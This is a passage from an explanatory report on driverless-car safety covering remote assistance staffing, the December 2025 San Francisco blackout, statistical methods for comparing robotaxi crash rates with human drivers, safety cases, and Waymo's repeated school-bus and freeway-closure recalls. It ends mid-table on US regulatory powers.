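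An exchange between a car and a remote worker takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. The car usually resolves the question before an answer arrives, and it may send a request even when it could proceed confidently without help. Nobody at Waymo continuously watches a car between requests, so a remote worker is unlikely to catch a mistake in a situation the car has not flagged as doubtful.

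Motional's process works more like an approval. Its car stops safely and sends a proposed plan with its request for help. The remote worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% in early 2026, after its software got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional did not publish the total number of interactions, so these percentages do not show whether its cars now need less help overall.

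All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Waymo pointed to a video in which a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter its path. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car can use its sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it has much less information for checking a remote worker's interpretation of a scene.

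### Remote driving and roadside crews

A person who drives a car remotely reacts to slightly delayed video, and their commands take time to reach the car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote assistant can tolerate a longer delay if the car can drive or wait safely in the meantime.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. A remote operator can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The company says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Operators can also nudge the car forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its destination.

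Aurora, by contrast, designed its trucks not to accept remote steering, braking or acceleration from anyone. The company argues that this also prevents outsiders from taking control that way. The drawback is that if the software cannot move a truck, the truck has to wait for someone to arrive.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Specially trained US staff do have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a fast road's travel lane onto the shoulder. The company had not used this tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Critics consider the distinction between advising a car and driving it less important than the industry suggests. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers,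 and that regulators should ask whether the car and its remote staff are acceptably safe together. His wording overlooks the difference in who steers, but the school bus case supports his broader point because the error arose in the interaction between the person and the car.

When remote help fails, someone has to go to the vehicle. Motional sends nearby field staff, and Waymo's crews retrieve cars manually. In San Francisco, firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to handle its vehicles, but moving one still takes time away from the emergency.

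### How many remote staff, and where

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per worker. The ratio for vehicles on the road was probably lower, since some would have been charging or under repair, but Waymo treats its own ratio as confidential.

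Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the company's remote workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Later that month, Waymo told Markey in a letter that about half of them are there. The other six companies told Markey that their remote staff work in the United States.

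| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |
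| May Mobility | Ann Arbor (Michigan) | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |

Markey's office argues that Waymo's overseas staff add risk because their signals take longer and because they hold Philippine driving licences instead of US ones. The delay is a weak objection to remote assistance, since a tenth of a second matters little compared with the seconds a person needs to look and reply. The objection about licences is stronger, because the staff interpret American road scenes. Waymo says it trains overseas workers on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police, to a US-based team. It also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit the programme in 2025 against the industry's best practice. Markey's office has announced plans for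 legislation covering where remote staff are located, their qualifications, signal delay, and what companies must report.

Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation started the power cut of 20 December 2025, in which Waymo cars held up traffic while they waited for remote confirmation. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi passenger services. Traffic signals began to go dark at about noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo started bringing some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and remote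 staff took longer to answer.

Waymo told the Senate a few weeks later that its cars resolve most requests by themselves. But a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits for the reply, so slow replies left cars stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 manual retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which probably confuses the number of stops with the number of cars. Some of the stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo at first withheld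 these numbers, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and still treats the length and location of each stop as confidential.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the agency that runs the city's streets and public transport, identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the cars that were already stuck.

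An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car on its way. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A fire crew heading for a burning building found another Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Firefighters at the substation had to move a car to make room for other crews. Seven of the reports involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

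The hotline was also backlogged. Dispatchers from the city's emergency call centre rang it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. SFMTA acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that it cannot cleanly separate the robotaxis' effect from that of the power cut. It also describes an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

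Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests there. Marking an area this way removes some human checks at junctions where the company once thought them prudent. This may be safer, since a car stopped in a junction is also a hazard, but Waymo has not published evidence comparing the two risks.

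Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. San Francisco disagrees and wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with public agencies, and disclosure of where and for how long vehicles stop. At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors doubted that Waymo's promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

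### Why a surge overwhelms the staff

A simple calculation shows how a fleet with enough staff on a normal day can run short within minutes. The request rate and the length of each request below are assumptions, since no company publishes them. The number of people kept busy is:

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles needs at least 25 remote staff if each vehicle sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. This assumes that requests arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If each vehicle sends ten requests an hour, the minimum rises to 250.

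With 70 people on duty, as at Waymo in February, staff would be busy about a third of the time on the normal day. In the surge they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, but the fleet would send 30,000. If each car stopped and sent nothing more until it got an answer, the queue would grow until only about 840 cars were moving, because 840 cars sending ten requests an hour each would match what staff can answer. The other 2,160 would be standing still, each waiting about 15 minutes for a reply. The real outage was milder, since it affected only part of the fleet and the cars crossed many dark signals without help.

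Employing 250 people for a rare event would cost more than reducing the requests, and most of them would usually have nothing to do. If marking the blacked-out area prevented nine in ten of the extra requests, the same fleet would need about 48 people, well within the 70 on duty. Another option, which works best before the cars are stuck, is to take robotaxis out of service when remote staff are overloaded. Zoox told Markey that it does this and monitors how busy its staff are.

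Waymo says its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves, which lowers the normal workload. The improvement helps less when many cars need help at once in a situation the software does not yet recognise, such as an earthquake that damages both roads and phone networks. Under the same assumptions, a fleet of 20,000 vehicles, which Waymo reportedly plans to have by the end of 2027, would need 167 remote staff on a normal day and nearly 1,700 during a tenfold surge in requests.

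## How can anyone tell whether a driverless vehicle is safe enough?

Most safety claims about driverless cars are based on crash counts. Researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in similar places. Waymo has now driven enough miles for this comparison to work well for injuries, though not yet for deaths. Crash counts also reveal little about faults that appear only in unusual conditions. Engineers therefore also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

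### How many miles it takes to count deaths

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. That is one death for every 91 million miles, so a small fleet could drive for years without a death even if it were more dangerous than human drivers.

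A simple formula gives the number of death-free miles that would rule out luck. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are must have no more than a 5% chance of the same clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3.0 ÷ r

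With r at 1.10 per 100 million, n is 272 million miles. The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

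The required mileage, n, also rises as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise n to 303 million miles, though a single quarter may not represent the year.

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 272 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of having none. A fleet that is 20% safer would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to give a good chance of detecting the difference.

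By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the formula. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another vehicle died, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

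Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. The human rate includes every death regardless of fault, however, so a fair comparison has to include these two as well. Each death in the count raises the number of miles needed:

| Fatal events in the count | Miles needed against 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles (all US roads) | Miles needed against 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles (city streets) |
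|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

The right-hand column is the closer match for Waymo. It uses data from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which found that human drivers in four areas where Waymo operates were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. This rate is higher than the national one partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.

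In June 2026, Waymo was about 15 million miles short of the distance required with two fatal crashes. In August, a man in Dallas died after an SUV hit him and he came into contact with a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. This third death raised the requirement to 352 million miles. Waymo doesn't yet claim a reduction in deaths alone, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

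### What the injury counts show

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they give clearer results sooner. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers in its five longest-established areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company with automated vehicles, and the human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts. The rates below are crashes per million miles on surface streets, through June 2026.

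| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |

We calculated the intervals from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures and treated the human benchmark as exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

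The largest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. A car struck from behind can often do little to prevent the crash.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. Their paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles and reports 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87–99%.

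The main independent check comes from Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Their study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60–75%). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower (interval 68–89%).

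The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes. There were also too few crashes with cyclists, only three, to support a conclusion.

The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a reason for caution about such descriptions after using a language model to classify crashes from the companies' texts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model reached that conclusion from the text in only seven. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how companies frame their accounts.

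The IIHS result is nevertheless fairly robust. The researchers classified 308 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars as too minor to report. About 139 of those would have to be reportable for Waymo's rate to equal that of human drivers. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the incidents classified as too minor. If the same share of Waymo's 308 incidents is counted as reportable, its rate is still about 44% lower than the human rate.

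Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for the overall driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo's involvement makes this study less independent than the IIHS study.

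No comparable result exists for other robotaxi companies. They must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### Is the comparison fair?

The human benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it is easier than matching an attentive driver. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo also compares its software with a model of an attentive driver, but only in simulated conflicts.

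People also leave many crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to compensate. This correction uses a national estimate, which may not fit every city. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

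The choice of roads has a larger effect. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark but 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap. IIHS also used an urban region that extends to Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Waymo's weighting is probably the better match for where its cars drive, but it puts the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco at 90%, compared with about 76% using the IIHS figures.

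Neither comparison covers snow or freeways. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. Its benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day. Analysts further object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures therefore cannot show how safe the cars would be in a snowy city or on country roads.

Empty cars make injury figures look better because nobody is inside to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of automated vehicles' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The gap shrank by about 42% when Jang included only occupied automated vehicles. Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside the car. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which they deployed also fell by 82%, which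 is strong evidence that empty cars do not account for most of the improvement.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that empty driving also adds traffic. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, its injury crash rate per mile with a passenger is twice the published rate, or about 1.3 per million miles, which is still about a third of the human benchmark.

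The software also changes while researchers are counting miles. Waymo combines all its driverless miles since the service began, although the current software did not drive most of them. Waymo says that smaller samples would give less certain results and that recent miles dominate the total. It drove about 100 million of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026, after reaching 170.7 million by December 2025. Even so, an average over many software versions could hide a new fault for months.

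### What a low crash rate can hide

Suppose a robotaxi meets an unusual junction layout once every million miles, and its software causes an injury crash in one of every 50 encounters. Few people would accept that risk at a junction. Yet it would raise the overall rate by only 0.02 injury crashes per million miles, from 0.67 to 0.69, and a 3% increase is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Because the cars share their software, a fleet five times as large would cause about five times as many of these injuries.

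Injury counts leave out errors that hurt nobody. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a nearby waterway. Waymo told regulators that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross but had continued at reduced speed, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because other cars could have done the same with passengers aboard.

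Crash rates also leave out incidents in which a car passes a stopped school bus or blocks an emergency vehicle without hitting anything. They do not count the 40-minute delay in an ambulance's arrival during San Francisco's power cut.

### How a safety case deals with rare events

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on city streets in San Antonio", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence. For flooding, the smaller claims might be that the car detects standing water, stops if it cannot determine the depth, and can then turn round or wait safely. The evidence could include track tests at different depths, simulations and recordings from public roads. The safety case must also include an argument for why this evidence is enough for real floods, which differ in current, lighting and road slope.

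In San Antonio the car detected the water but responded wrongly. A good safety case might have exposed the problem earlier by requiring separate evidence for detection and response, without waiting for enough floods to calculate a rate.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It lists hazards and topics that the developer must address, but it does not prescribe a maximum crash rate or particular tests. It also requires an assessor who is independent of the people who wrote the case. Companies must track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case no longer holds. For example, a company could count how often its cars enter standing water and investigate the first occurrence, before anyone is injured. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

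Waymo says it assesses each new software release against its own criteria and uses a safety case to explain why the result is safe enough. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves room for judgement about what is reasonable.

Simulation provides some evidence about events too rare to count. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the cars avoid typical human errors, but it is much weaker evidence about errors that only a machine would make, because the crashes all came from human driving.

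Safety cases have weaknesses of their own. A company with a launch date has an incentive to look for evidence that supports its claims, and a hazard that nobody thought of will be missing from the argument. Independent reviewers can reduce both problems if they have enough time, access and technical knowledge. If the company keeps the case confidential, everyone else has to trust the reviewers.

### Safer than whom, and by how much?

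The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the wording of the existing test for careless driving, which compares a driver with a competent and careful one.

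This standard is stricter than the average used in crash studies, which includes drivers who are drunk or reading messages. It also suits individual decisions better. A careful and competent driver would not continue into water that might be too deep, even if they had rarely crashed before. No database records the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, so regulators need to estimate it or judge how such a driver would act in particular situations.

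People disagree about how much safer than human drivers driverless cars should have to be. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025. If cars that were 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would save about 370 lives a year. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

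Streetsblog takes the opposite view, that human driving is far too low a standard and public transport would save more lives. Teoh and his colleagues also warn that a fleet is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. They note that the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise each ended because of a single crash. A widely reported failure could delay the benefits for years, which weakens the case for an early launch.

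A regulator could build in a margin by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below the chosen benchmark. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate across all four areas is at most 40% of the human average, so it would pass even if the benchmark were a careful driver with half the average crash rate. In San Francisco alone, the 25 crashes give an interval of roughly 42% to 96% of the regional average. Waymo would narrowly pass there against the average driver, but the data could not show that it was as safe as the careful one.

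## What happens when driverless vehicles repeat a mistake, and who can stop them?

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo updated the software across its fleet for each problem, but violations continued. The recall filings mention no collisions from either problem, so crash rates do not capture these errors. Stopping them depends on who learns about them and who has the power to act.

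### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In mid-September 2025, most of Waymo's fleet received software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. This software interacted with an older feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. As a result, a car would stop for a school bus, classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing either part alone might not have revealed the fault.

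Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Every affected car received corrected software between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software.

A recall of this kind is a legal notice and doesn't require any car to go to a garage. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify the regulator and the public once it decides a defect affects safety, even if it has already fixed the defect. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo issued an earlier recall in May 2025 for 1,212 cars that had trouble detecting chains and gates, months after it had updated the cars.

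Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when pupils usually travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to stop operating near schools, according to the district's account in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Waymo would have lost some trips by pausing during those hours, but the pause would have protected children there whether or not the software fix worked.

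The violations continued after the November update. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether a school bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No". The update could not have prevented this, because it corrected the car's own reasoning and the error came from a person. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) found that five human drivers also passed the bus.

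On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

That reply is encouraging but weak evidence. A citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it, and the first known case, in September 2025, led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, before and after each update. Waymo could probably calculate this from its driving records, but it has not published it.

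### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at Waymo, acknowledged at the time that higher speeds make freeway collisions more severe, according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that entered a construction zone that month, said it sped up among construction signs and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls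 thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to some cars not recognising the construction zone and some giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a feature meant to keep the car out of a bus's way made it drive on when it should have waited.

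The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. According to an amended filing published by NHTSA, Waymo began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

The errors had returned by autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a further recall filing that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, involving both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. On 6 November Waymo changed the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

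California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone and another that tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. The DMV dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The three-car incident the DMV cited may therefore be separate from the one that followed the software change, or one of the dates may be wrong.

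The ban covers testing and passenger service on freeways, and it will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other US markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

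### Why a fix for the whole fleet can fail

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024).

Shared software also makes repairs fast. In both November 2025 and June 2026, Waymo updated its whole fleet in about two weeks. But an update can reach every car before anyone has enough evidence that it works, especially if the error is rare.

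Suppose a car enters a closed lane in one of every 10,000 encounters with a freeway closure, and an update halves that rate. If engineers test the update in 5,000 encounters and entries occur independently, the engineers have a 78% chance of seeing no entries. They would have had a 61% chance with the old software, so a test with no entries would be only weak evidence that the update helped. To be 95% confident that the new rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters without an entry. Waymo has not published how often its cars encounter closures, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

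Simulation can supply many more encounters, but only the kinds engineers think to include. Construction crews may close a ramp with a sign, a lane with cones, or a whole road with a patrol car. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo introduced measures for ramps closed with a sign, but a month later its cars drove between cones.

Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who also criticised Waymo's account of its remote staff, argued after the June recall that repeated failures cast doubt on how the company validates quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (Koopman, 2026), he also asks why Waymo did not file these fixes as recalls from the start. His criticism looks stronger after the autumn's events. Still, a company that finds a dangerous fault has good reason to release a partial fix at once, because months of testing would leave the old fault on the road.

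Waymo can avoid much of this dilemma by narrowing the operational design domain while its engineers work on the software. It did this for flooded roads in April 2026 by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April, although the final remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. Such a restriction is easier to verify than a change in driving behaviour, because a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. However, avoiding freeways makes many trips longer, which is a commercial drawback, and the protection ends when the restriction is lifted. Waymo returned to freeways after the April incidents and again in June, and both times its cars entered closed lanes again.

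### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Regulators can only act on what they know, and the company usually holds the best evidence. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in October 2023 after it gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over, which was its normal response to a side impact and was meant to bring it to a safe state. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured her.

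Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably prevented regulators from seeing all of it. Staff had also decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm found no evidence that staff had tried to mislead regulators, though it criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude towards regulators. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the firm's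 conclusion on intent deserves some caution.

Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The permit suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads within weeks of the crash, while the federal penalties came about a year later. But the DMV could order the suspension only once it had the missing information. If companies had to hand over the complete recording and a written description of everything the car did, regulators would rely less on a video call.

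### Who holds which power in the United States

No single US authority can both assess a robotaxi's software before launch and remove it from the road everywhere.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
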